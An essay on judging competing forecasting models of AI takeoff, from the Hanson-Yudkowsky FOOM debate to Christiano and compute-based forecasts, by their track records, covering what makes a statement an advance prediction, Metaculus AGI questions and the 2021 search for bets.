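# Scoring competing models of AI progress by their past predictions

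## The competing models and the dispute over their records

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on forecasting models of AI progress, which are sets of beliefs about what drives AI capability. A forecasting model need not contain any equations, and several influential ones contain hardly any. People who hold incompatible models often each point to past events as proof that theirs is the better one, and an outsider who cannot settle the technical arguments has to decide how much weight to give those claims.

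The best-known case began in late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange in about 700 pages. Their subject was takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They disagreed about its speed and, more sharply, about how widely it would spread.

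Practical plans depend on whether AI takeoff is slow or fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that a slow takeoff would give governments a visible warning and give researchers time to test systems slightly below human ability. In a fast takeoff, researchers would need a theory of how to control transformative AI in advance, without trial and error, at a time when conventional wisdom might still put it thirty years away. People deciding where to put money or a career have to make that choice before a takeoff shows which model was right.

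### Four models

Yudkowsky expected what he and Hanson called "foom", a fast, local jump in one AI's capability to far above everything else. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, though he said his argument would still hold if the jump took two years. He reasoned that natural selection built human brains, which then accumulated science while their own design stayed nearly fixed. An AI that can rewrite its own thinking algorithms could use its thinking to improve how it thinks, so its gains would compound like reinvested interest on a bond. Yudkowsky thought this feedback loop would either fizzle out or run away, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, so a small team could find the few missing insights and leave the rest of the world behind.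 As evidence he pointed to human evolution, since our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet we can build vastly more than chimpanzees can.

Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow very quickly, but he disputed that the growth would be "local". In his model, capability comes from slowly accumulating content (knowledge, skills and working habits) and from many small innovations that different people make in different places. He cited Douglas Engelbart as a cautionary example. Engelbart's team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to overtaking anyone. Hanson argued that minds, like cities, work well because thousands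 of details are right, and that no grand theory would let a planner vastly improve a city all at once. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this misdescribed his scenario. He said programmers would first spend some years pushing the AI to a critical point, and from there it would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach nanotechnology.

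Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". His model has growth that is very fast by historical standards but continuous. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the economy. Chimpanzees are again the obvious counterexample, since they have most of our biology and almost none of our effect on the planet. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of neglected ability, whereas companies select for usefulness all the time and leave fewer such gains to be found. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript that goes through the essay passage by passage, Yudkowsky objected that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10%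 of the impact. He asked which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Christiano was only moderately confident in his view and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Compute-based forecasters instead estimate how much computation a human-level mind needs, extrapolate the supply of computation, and predict the date when supply will meet that need. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and concluded that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the same curve to continue even after machines had become superintelligent. Yudkowsky objected that the curve reflects how quickly human engineers improve chips. Minds running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds,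 and it would be odd if they still took eighteen months to develop the next generation of hardware. Ajeya Cotra later replaced the single threshold with a probability distribution over the computation needed to train a transformative AI, given present ideas. Tom Davidson's more recent model, which *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His model is compute-based but predicts a takeoff much like Christiano's, so the four models partly overlap.

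### What each model implied about the years beforehand

Each of these models fits the past, which is part of why they are hard to score. Yudkowsky can cite the rise of humans, Hanson the farming and industrial revolutions, Christiano the smooth growth of British output through industrialisation, and Kurzweil a long run of better chips. These are retrodictions, meaning explanations of events already known to have happened, and a clever advocate can usually find one. Yudkowsky himself complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side offers its favourite analogy and ignores the other's. No one can yet grade the models on takeoff as a whole, because it is not over. They can be scored today only on what they implied about the period before very capable AI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says most of the disagreement is about that period. He thinks weaker systems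 will already have radically transformed the world by the time powerful ones exist.

He restated this as a prediction that anyone could check against economic statistics: world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every twenty-five years, or roughly 3% growth a year, while a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year. No such doubling has happened, so the test is still open and will stay open as long as growth remains ordinary.

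Yudkowsky's model gives an observer much less to look for. He told Christiano that he expected world output to stay on its usual trend, growing around 5% a year, until a sudden end. He expected this partly because regulators might never let a system good enough to drive cars do so before a far more dangerous system appeared. He also granted that people could always look back afterwards and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the final one. His model therefore implies a decade of unremarkable economic growth, but someone who had never thought about AI would have expected the same. The parts of his model that later events could contradict are his incidental claims about how much algorithms matter relative to hardware, how large the successful team would be, and how hard rival projects would find it to use each other's improvements.

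Hanson's model makes more predictions about the intermediate years because it largely describes the industry that produces AI. It predicts that designs will converge, as they did for cars and computers after an early period of wild variety, and that teams will copy and buy from one another and improve together. It also predicts that successes will tend to come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, and that no single project will pull far ahead on everything at once. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely than not that whole brain emulation, the computer simulation of a scanned human brain (an "em"), would arrive before AI programmed by hand.

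Compute-based forecasts predict how much hardware will be available by a given date and claim that this much is enough for human-level thought. Anybody can check the hardware prediction year by year, and Yudkowsky judged in 2008 that Moravec had "more or less nailed it". Reaching the predicted date didn't settle whether the hardware was sufficient, since nobody knew what program to run. Yudkowsky guessed that Moravec had set the requirement too high and that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008, or possibly of 1996, could do the job.

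### The claims about the record

In 2021, during the discussion of Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that, judged by how history went, he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in their FOOM debate. He added that his early view of how important general AI would be had held up better than those of most effective altruists at the time. The remark mattered because many readers give his estimates of AI risk unusual weight, and it drew two sorts of reply.

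The first is that no such record exists. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) quotes the claim and calls it after-the-fact opinion. It draws a comparison with a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be near, declines to say when, and takes credit every time the market falls. It argues that a track record requires forecasts with stated probabilities and an agreed way of judging them, which an old debate full of vague claims lacks. The post does credit Yudkowsky for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan and with Christiano, because someone who bets at least risks being shown wrong.

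Others accept that there is a record and find it mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) checks the predictions in the debate book on which the following fifteen years supplied strong evidence, and concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better". The reviewer would accept anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how a reader weights the topics. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's whole career and saw a bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, but conceded that he had picked his examples and that they might not be representative. One commenter responded that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but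 answered that originality does not establish that a person's probabilities deserve unusual weight.

The first reply seems too strict if it means that the debate provides no evidence. Both men put views in writing, with dates, and some of those views would have misled a reader about the next fifteen years. But the reply is right about the 2021 claim as Yudkowsky stated it, because he was a party to the debate, chose which developments counted, and judged the result himself.

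### Comparing models by what happened

An observation favours the model that gave it the higher probability beforehand, and the larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the more strongly it does so. Suppose the first of two models implied an 80% chance that AI projects would use vastly more hardware within ten years, and the second implied a 20% chance. If hardware use then grows vastly, the evidence favours the first model by four to one. An outsider who had thought the second model four times as likely as the first should now think them equally likely. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic in the 2008 debate to argue that if a machine that reasons correctly reports an 80% chance that a fair coin came up heads, a listener can infer that it has seen four-to-one evidence for heads.

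A correct prediction doesn't favour a model over a rival that made the same prediction with the same confidence, which is why years of normal growth provide so little evidence for choosing between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's models. A model can also gain from an event that its own supporters thought unlikely. If it gave the event a 10% chance and the rival gave it 1%, the evidence favours the model by ten to one. A person who says only that a trend may continue or may break has spread the probability so evenly that neither result can change their score much.

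Applying the idea requires probabilities, and Hanson and Yudkowsky gave none for most of their claims. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* works around this by imagining two readers, one who believed Hanson and one who believed Yudkowsky, and asking which of them later events would have surprised more. Greater surprise stands in for lower probability, so this is the same kind of comparison. But the reviewer has to infer each reader's surprise from loosely worded passages, many years later and already knowing what happened.

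## What makes a statement an advance prediction

Comparing how much later events would have surprised two readers only works if the texts they read committed their authors to something. An advance prediction is a statement that was recorded before anyone knew the outcome and that some possible outcome would have shown to be wrong. People who accept this definition still disagree about how much more a statement needs before it can count for or against a forecaster. They argued about this at length in May 2022, in the comments on the post that denied Yudkowsky had any forecasting track record.

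### The strict standard

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a writer using the name Jotto999 sets four conditions for anyone who wants credit as a forecaster. Such a person must have registered their forecasts in advance, worded them clearly enough that people agree whether the event happened, attached probabilities, and made enough forecasts to rule out luck and selective quotation. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, described Jotto999 as a forecaster on Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities on public questions, revise them as news arrives, and receive scores once the answers are known.

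Registering a forecast protects against faulty memory, since people who know how things turned out tend to recall having half expected it. But the forecast must also be one that could turn out wrong. The post's recession pundit does speak beforehand, and the dated broadcasts could be found, but no state of the market would ever have proved the pundit wrong. A forecast such as "Output will fall for two quarters running before the end of next year" could be proved wrong, and the post requires wording that clear.

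A hit or a miss means little without a probability attached. One commenter, niplav, noted that a public registry of bets listed two that Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. In one of them, he had staked 1 against his opponent's 20. A bet at those odds is worth taking if the chance of winning is above about 5%, so it can be worth taking even for someone who expects to lose most bets of that kind. Probabilities also let a reader check calibration, which means checking, for example, that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

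Many forecasts are needed because a few can be right by luck. A person who tosses a coin to answer three yes-or-no questions gets all three right one time in eight, so among a hundred pundits who only guess, about a dozen will have perfect records. Peter McCluskey, defending Yudkowsky in the thread, recalled that he had tried to time the stock market once and bought on 23 March 2020, the day of that year's low. Jotto999 replied that this added little. Among many investors, we would expect someone to make a single well-timed purchase by chance.

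In a passage that the post quotes, Yudkowsky had already given two reasons for withholding numbers. He feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions", and he thought that dwelling on timelines was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that someone who is very uncertain can state a very wide range. They also rejected the excuse that short-range questions reveal nothing about long-range judgement. They allowed that calibrated and uncalibrated forecasters may both do no better than chance thirty years out, but argued that anyone who does beat chance at that range is more likely to have been calibrated over three years. This argument is sound, but it does not show how much of the skill carries over.

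Almost nobody meets this standard. In a later review of the post, David Manheim agreed that almost none of the confidence people place in predictions is based on calibration data. He thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, because few people in that community have a significant record of scored forecasts.

### The looser standard

Several objectors held that dated verbal claims are evidence, though weaker than scored forecasts, and had no wish to defend the pundit. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote in the thread that Yudkowsky's remarks about timelines, followed by a shift on Metaculus in the same direction, justified a very small change of mind. He added that almost all of his knowledge had come from such small changes.

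Bensinger must be right in principle, because an old paragraph can show that its author thought an outcome more likely than a rival did, even if it contains no number. The strict conditions let other people verify how much more likely. Relaxing them is dangerous because small changes of mind add up to a large mistake if people remember the remarks that came true and forget the others.

In comments that Bensinger passed on, Elizabeth van Nostrand proposed as common ground that narrow, precise forecasting is much harder to fake than other kinds of prediction, but suits only a small subset of problems, often not the most important ones. She gave the example of an investor who knows that a share is overpriced but can't make money from that knowledge, because nothing in the investor's model implies when the price will fall.

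Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody would be left to calculate the score, as the commenter MondSemmel pointed out. Bets on it are also a problem, since whoever bets on extinction cannot collect afterwards. Yudkowsky bet Caplan at even odds on whether the world would survive until 2030. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that nobody can infer either party's confidence from the odds in such a bet, and Jotto999 agreed that this one gave very little information.

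It is also unclear whether Metaculus should be the benchmark. Jotto999 relies heavily on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how well people forecast political events. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes the analyst Ben Landau-Taylor on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Landau-Taylor says that Tetlock himself, with Karger and Atanasov, argues that these forecasts fall far short of the conditions under which pooling many people's estimates is useful. An individual can still state a probability and be scored on it later, but if they are right, a crowd's median date for AGI is less authoritative than its median forecast for next year's inflation.

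Bensinger also objected that Jotto999 had confused thinking Metaculus is wrong about one question with thinking oneself a better forecaster in general. A physicist, for example, may reasonably disagree with the site about a question in physics without making the broader claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI timelines, believed that his forecasts about AGI were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he expected to do worse than the site on most other subjects. He admitted that he had no record to prove the first belief, and thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo also persuaded Jotto999 to change one word of the post, which now accuses Yudkowsky of having "implied", rather than "claimed", a great forecasting record.

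Paul Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had not kept to one question. He said Yudkowsky had repeatedly claimed to predict things better than other people and had offered this as a reason to dismiss their arguments. A person can hold an opinion about AGI without a track record, but if they cite past foresight to overrule an argument, it seems right that others are entitled to inspect the record, because it is then part of the case.

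### A checklist

The two camps mostly agree about which features make a statement better evidence. They disagree about how many of them it can lack before it becomes worthless. A reader can therefore ask about the features in order:

1. **Is there a dated text?** A recollection that someone writes down afterwards has already passed through a mind that knows the outcome.
2. **What would have counted as wrong?** The reader should be able to describe the losing outcome using only the words on the page.
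3. **Did a rival expect otherwise?** If everyone expected the event, it cannot separate one model from another.
4. **Did the author give a probability, or do the words put a bound on one?** "More likely than not" means above 50%, and an ordinary bet at known odds sets a minimum.

The order matters because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, a precise probability is useless if nobody can describe the event it refers to. The list omits the demand for many forecasts because that applies only to a collection of statements.

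The commenter RHollerith recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that a program beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards AGI. RHollerith counted this as a successful prediction because AI began to succeed at many more things around the time of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Jotto999 replied that the remark "tells us essentially nothing", since no one could score how strong a sign of such progress AlphaGo was.

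The remark fails the first question. RHollerith admitted that the wording was not exact and that he had never written it down before, so the earliest text dates from six years after AlphaGo. Even with a transcript from 2005, the second question would be awkward, because Yudkowsky did not say that a program would beat the champions, or when. He said what it would mean if one did, so he would have been wrong only if a program had beaten them and the rest of AI had not advanced. Someone could reasonably have expected that outcome, since a chess program had beaten the world champion in 1997 and little had followed from it. The remark might therefore have made a decent advance prediction if anyone had written it down at the time.

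In April 2022, the Metaculus estimate for a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer. On 18 April, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that better reasoners spend their lives watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether it would be saner to forecast where the Metaculus estimate would be in three years. By 12 May, the estimate had moved about another five years closer, and he wrote that he had not changed his own mind. 80,000 Hours' *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?* (2022) also reported that the median for AGI had dropped from 2055 to 2040 after a run of striking new systems. Yudkowsky later wrote that his April remark had implied the estimate would move closer again within three years, and he claimed it as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

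Yudkowsky's tweet has a date, but because he phrased it as a question, it is much harder to find an outcome that would have proved him wrong. Eli Tyre observed that if the estimate had not changed, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, though more likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet.

The commenter artifex accepted for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky's statement was a prediction, but objected that most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same one. Because the Metaculus estimate fluctuates so much, artifex gave an 80% chance to a five-year shortening within three years and an 85% chance to a five-year lengthening. Both happened, as the estimate moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later to March 2038. If an ordinary forecaster would have said 80%, even complete certainty would have earned Yudkowsky a ratio of only 1.25 to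 one.

His tweet can also be read as predicting that the estimate would be earlier at the end of the three years, not just at some point during them. Forecasters who know which way their estimate will move should move it now, so a sensible crowd should give roughly even odds to either direction. On this reading, Yudkowsky did disagree with a rival, the crowd, and he was right. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) stood at April 2030 in early 2025, a decade earlier than the 2040 that 80,000 Hours had reported. This result could favor him over the crowd by at most about two to one, and only if the reader supplies the prediction for him. The direction alone was also a poor guide to the date. In the discussion of *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, one reader extended the trend since the start of 2022 and got an arrival date of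 Halloween 2023.

**"Median well before 2050".** In December 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, with evident reluctance, that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution for AGI "whose median seems to fall well before 2050". Of the three statements, this one best qualifies as an advance prediction. The text has a date, and a median gives a probability because it puts an even chance on each side. There was also a rival forecast, since by Bensinger's account the Metaculus figure was then about 2052 and moved to 2035 only afterwards.

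The second question is the weak point. "Well before 2050" might mean 2030 or 2042, and no single arrival date can refute a median, since half the probability lies beyond it. Suppose a reader takes the phrase to mean a median of 2040, and a rival with a median of 2052 would have given 35% to AGI by 2040. If AGI arrives by then, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by 50 to 35, and if it does not, the evidence favours the rival by 65 to 50. A very early arrival might count for much more, but Yudkowsky did not say how much probability he placed on the next few years.

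Bensinger was willing to give some credit already, because Metaculus forecasts had moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Jotto999 objected that the outcome of a forecast about AGI is the arrival of AGI, and that changes in other people's forecasts are only weakly related to it. The objection is correct, but the movement is still some evidence if those forecasters know anything about the subject. By late 2026 the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of general AI was 15 April 2030. Unless the forecasters are badly wrong, Yudkowsky's statement will turn out to have been right about the direction.

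### Why careful questions about AGI still go wrong

All of this assumes that people will recognise AGI when it comes. Jotto999 had heard several people insist that its arrival would be unambiguous because everyone would just know, and thought they were misled by dramatic mental images. Christiano shared the worry. He expected many AGI forecasts to have a few years of slack at best, and to be completely reinterpreted at worst. He could already imagine someone arguing in 2022 that AGI had arrived.

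Metaculus's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), opened in August 2020, is a serious attempt to prevent this. The rules, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces, require one unified system to get through a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which human judges try to identify it as a machine. The same system must assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions and do very well on programming problems.

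Even so, the wording leaves gaps. The system has to pass the conversation test "reliably", yet a single demonstration is enough. A "sufficiently similar" test also counts, and Metaculus's administrators decide whether it was well designed. A judge might identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids, which has little to do with intelligence. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, looked for ways an earlier version of the rules could fail to serve their purpose. He suggested that a test might run ten minutes short, or go ahead without audio because someone had spilled coffee on the speakers. He thought it most likely that the AI's owner would not be interested enough to run the test.

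This also bears on the dispute over the 2022 remarks. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a system that could both handle language and play video games. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that it should have surprised nobody, since it combined components that researchers had already published. But David Johnston, who was forecasting the Metaculus question on weak AGI, said he had never much doubted the components. He had doubted whether anyone would bother to combine word tasks and games in a single system, as the question's rules required. After Gato did that, he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. People forecasting that question had to take Gato into account, even if it was reasonable to ignore it when thinking about AI in general, so part of Yudkowsky's criticism may have been aimed at people who were answering a different question.

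Predictions can be hard to grade even when the forecaster wrote the rules. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave probabilities for ten things AI might be able to do by the end of the year, about 80% for the easier ones and 20% for the harder ones. She graded them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). One of the harder ones was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified their proofs or counterexamples. When Cotra announced that AI had reached the milestone, several people replied that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had mainly been thinking of the mathematics, so she called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". She also marked as unclear whether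 AI could organise a child's birthday party, because every component seemed to exist but nobody had publicly shown AI doing it.

Hobson offered a historical version of the difficulty. Suppose somebody in 1970 had predicted that future technical progress would lie more in computers than in rockets. That person was plainly right, but it is hard to write a test for the claim even in hindsight. Jotto999 replied that the forecaster could have used a basket of questions, each approaching the idea from a different side:

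- the share of economic output from computing compared with rocketry
- the growth in the power of the largest computer compared with the longest distance a rocket had travelled
- the number of people who owned a computer compared with the number who had flown in a rocket
- the fall in the cost of computation compared with the cost of lifting a kilogram into space

A loophole in one of these would hardly matter if the others agreed, and the forecaster could have attached a probability to each.

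Choosing a basket of items is harder for AGI, because the forecasting models differ on whether the items would arrive together. Christiano sometimes answers questions about timelines with a milestone such as capturing more than 1% of the sun's energy. He expects the most ambitious milestones to come within months of one another, in which case it hardly matters which one a question uses. Jotto999 doubted this, because industry might expand explosively in space while growth on Earth, controlled by established powers, stayed slower. The choice of items can also bias the result. Cotra noted that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI.

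## Why so few testable predictions survive from 2008 to 2015

A set of questions like the one Jotto999 described, written in 2008, would have settled much of the argument over Yudkowsky's and Hanson's records, but neither man wrote one, and few of their contemporaries did. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano in 2021 whether he was on record as expecting AlphaGo to win, Christiano had to search his old comments on the website LessWrong for mentions of Go.

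Forecasters between 2008 and 2015 mostly described an end state, and rivals often agreed about what would come before it. They also had few places to record forecasts and some reasons not to publish their numbers. Most of the direct evidence for these explanations comes from the autumn of 2021, when Christiano and Yudkowsky spent many hours looking for something to bet on, so applying it to the earlier period takes some guesswork.

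### Predicting the destination but not the path

Yudkowsky holds that the destination of AI is easier to predict than the path. One of his defenders compared this with spaceflight, where people can know from physics that humans will one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his more confident statements were about what happens after AI rises out of the "atmosphere" and the turbulence subsides. He did not think he knew much about the period before that.

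His expectations for the earlier period were so broad that almost no outcome would have contradicted them. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought AI might go from below human ability to far above it in two hours or in a couple of years. He said that if self-driving cars went on sale, he would learn very little from it about how much time remained.

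Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, concluded that Yudkowsky's view either makes no near-term predictions that differ from the obvious ones, or makes only predictions about predictability, which are hard to bet on. Christiano thought it odd that one deep truth about AI would surprise people like him, yet Yudkowsky could name no similar facts sooner. Ajeya Cotra, a participant in the 2021 conversations, argued that Yudkowsky was less agnostic than he sounded. She reasoned that he was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, which is a narrower claim, so he ought to disagree with ordinary forecasters about something before 2030. Yudkowsky answered that the disagreements would come in the "terminal phase".

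The spaceflight comparison shows that such a position is coherent. People could trust Newtonian mechanics about the Moon because it had been right about so much else, including eclipses and the return of comets. But Yudkowsky's model of intelligence had no comparable record of smaller successes, which is what his critics were asking for.

Other forecasters also made claims about endpoints. Hanson thought brain emulations would probably come before hand-programmed AI, which implies little about any year in which neither exists. Hans Moravec published dates, but his readers still disagree about which one was his prediction for humanlike AI. In his 1988 book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and an ordinary $1,000 computer to have as much by 2030. Yudkowsky chose the earlier date, whereas Christiano and Cotra chose the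 later one. Moravec was badly wrong on Yudkowsky's reading but may well turn out to be right on the other.

This explanation is well supported for Yudkowsky, who gave it himself. It is less complete for the 2008 debate, in which he and Robin Hanson also made incidental claims about how the AI industry would work.

### Agreement before the disputed threshold

Yudkowsky summarised his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. The two stories look much alike until the end begins. Both men also knew that "superforecasters", the people who scored best in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, tend to extend existing trends. If Christiano predicted that Moore's law would stay on trend for three years, Yudkowsky would predict the same, because he had no special knowledge to the contrary.

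Yudkowsky also said he cared much less than Christiano about how much money went into a company like Intel, and had never tried to become expert in such things. He had no opinion of his own on many of the quantities that Christiano was ready to forecast.

Christiano doubted that he and Yudkowsky agreed. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break and DeepMind's lead over other laboratories, and underestimated how steadily spending on AI would grow. But he also said that if they did agree about everything before the end, neither could claim that events had supported his model over the other's, which seems right.

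Agreement is a better explanation for the lack of tests between these two than between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson openly disagreed about whether AI projects would share improvements and how much hand-collected knowledge an AI would need. They could have turned those disagreements into testable questions by adding a date and a threshold.

### Where people could record a forecast

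Places to record forecasts existed before 2008, though few people used them for AI. The Foresight Exchange, a play-money market based on Hanson's proposals, opened in 1994. Long Bets, a site for public wagers, opened in 2002 with a $20,000 bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which.

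PredictionBook, where users record a prediction with a probability and later mark the result, launched in 2008, and Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong in October 2009. The site had no editors to commission questions, so it had only the AI questions its users happened to write. From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran the tournament in which Tetlock's team competed. Its roughly 500 questions covered elections, wars, treaties and markets, but not AI. Metaculus opened in late 2015, too late to collect forecasts from this period, and its question about general AI dates from 2020.

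The dates are well established, but a lack of forecasting venues cannot explain much by itself. To record a forecast, someone only has to publish a number on a dated page, and both debaters had a widely read blog. Hanson had also been arguing for years that people should bet on scientific disputes.

Agreeing on a bet is easier when someone else has already written the question. The one bet from the 2021 search began when a commenter pointed out that Metaculus forecasters gave about an 8% chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%. The question already had rules, and writing them had been the slow part of every other attempt.

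Even a good venue attracts few forecasts about the distant future. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, one user sold the market on the IMO question down from 58% to 40% and thought the price was a bargain, but complained that the bet would lock up the money for years. Anyone betting in 2008 on the AI of the 2020s would have faced a much longer wait.

### Reasons to keep numbers private

Christiano pushed harder for bets than anyone, but in 2022 he admitted that he and Yudkowsky might both end up worse off for making them, because it is easier to throw a mistake in someone's face than to gloat about a win. He added that anyone who bets quickly can be fairly sure they have overlooked some reason their position is foolish.

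Bets also suffer from adverse selection, meaning that the people who accept an offer tend to know something the offerer does not. Yudkowsky raised this problem about a list of things he thought AI would be unable to do until very late. An opponent would choose the items whose difficulty he had misjudged, so he would inevitably lose some bets. He suggested that the losses should count against him only if he lost more than half.

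He also gave a reason specific to AI. He expected progress to need at least one more big idea, but he would not suggest any because he did not want anyone to build the thing he was afraid of. He did rate ideas that Christiano named, and Christiano noticed that changes he rated as "big" were already happening more than once a year, so another one would not show which of them was right.

These reasons must be reconciled with how boldly the same people spoke. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the sort of person who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 was unprepared for AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano asked how Yudkowsky could hold that record against Christiano's way of reasoning without believing his own predictions were better.

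Fear of embarrassment is a poor explanation for the silence of someone who publicly predicts human extinction. It might explain why a person prefers claims that nobody can score, but it hardly justifies that preference. Worry about helping AI developers is a reasonable ground for withholding technical ideas but not forecasts of results, because a laboratory can't learn how to build anything from a guess at a test score or next year's revenue from coding assistants. Adverse selection is a reason to refuse a bet, but a person can publish a probability without offering to bet on it.

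These incentives explain the lack of bets better than the lack of numbers. The simplest explanation for the lack of numbers is Yudkowsky's reply when Christiano said he liked betting on quantities: "I don't think I know numbers." All of this is self-report from 2021 and 2022, and nobody can check how much the same motives mattered a decade earlier.

### The search for bets in 2021

Christiano began by offering to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Cotra joined the conversations on the chat service Discord and suggested compromises. They discussed at least eight proposals, which ran into different kinds of problems.

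**Economic growth.** Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed sharply about whether world output would double over four years before it doubled in one, but Yudkowsky could win a bet on this only as the world was ending. Christiano later proposed a version with a limit of 2045, under which Yudkowsky would also win if, for example, output grew 50% in a year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this was still unsatisfying because Yudkowsky had little chance of winning early.

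Yudkowsky named levels of spending and pay that he would count as evidence for Christiano's view. Spending more than $50 billion on a single AI project would favour Christiano slightly, and spending $10 trillion might favour him by something like twenty to one. Ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year would also count. But Christiano didn't expect many programmers ever to earn even $10 million a year, or anyone to spend $10 trillion training one model until after the dangerous period had passed. These signs could only help Christiano and had no deadline, so their absence would prove nothing.

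Cotra suggested betting on how many of a group of standard AI benchmarks, such as the MATH set of competition problems, would show a sudden jump above trend. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a jump. He also expected laboratories to aim at whatever people measured, which tends to keep measured progress close to trend.

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would go from competent to superhuman faster in each new field, as it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano also expected this to take years rather than decades in future, and offered to give figures. Yudkowsky expected that someone would collect the data and find a shortening trend, and that he and Christiano would then both claim to have predicted it.

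Christiano expected revenue from Codex to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double each year. Yudkowsky considered betting on "literally anything else but that". However, neither would have been surprised if revenue had not grown, and competition could keep it low even if the product became much more useful.

Yudkowsky thought gains from a single idea were the most promising subject for a testable prediction. Christiano said he would be surprised if, within a few years, one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling computation. He then checked the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and found gains of roughly 10 to 100 times in translation. He counted this as evidence against his view but expected such gains to shrink as fields became more crowded. The two never agreed on which fields were crowded enough, and laboratories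 rarely publish the comparisons needed to test the prediction.

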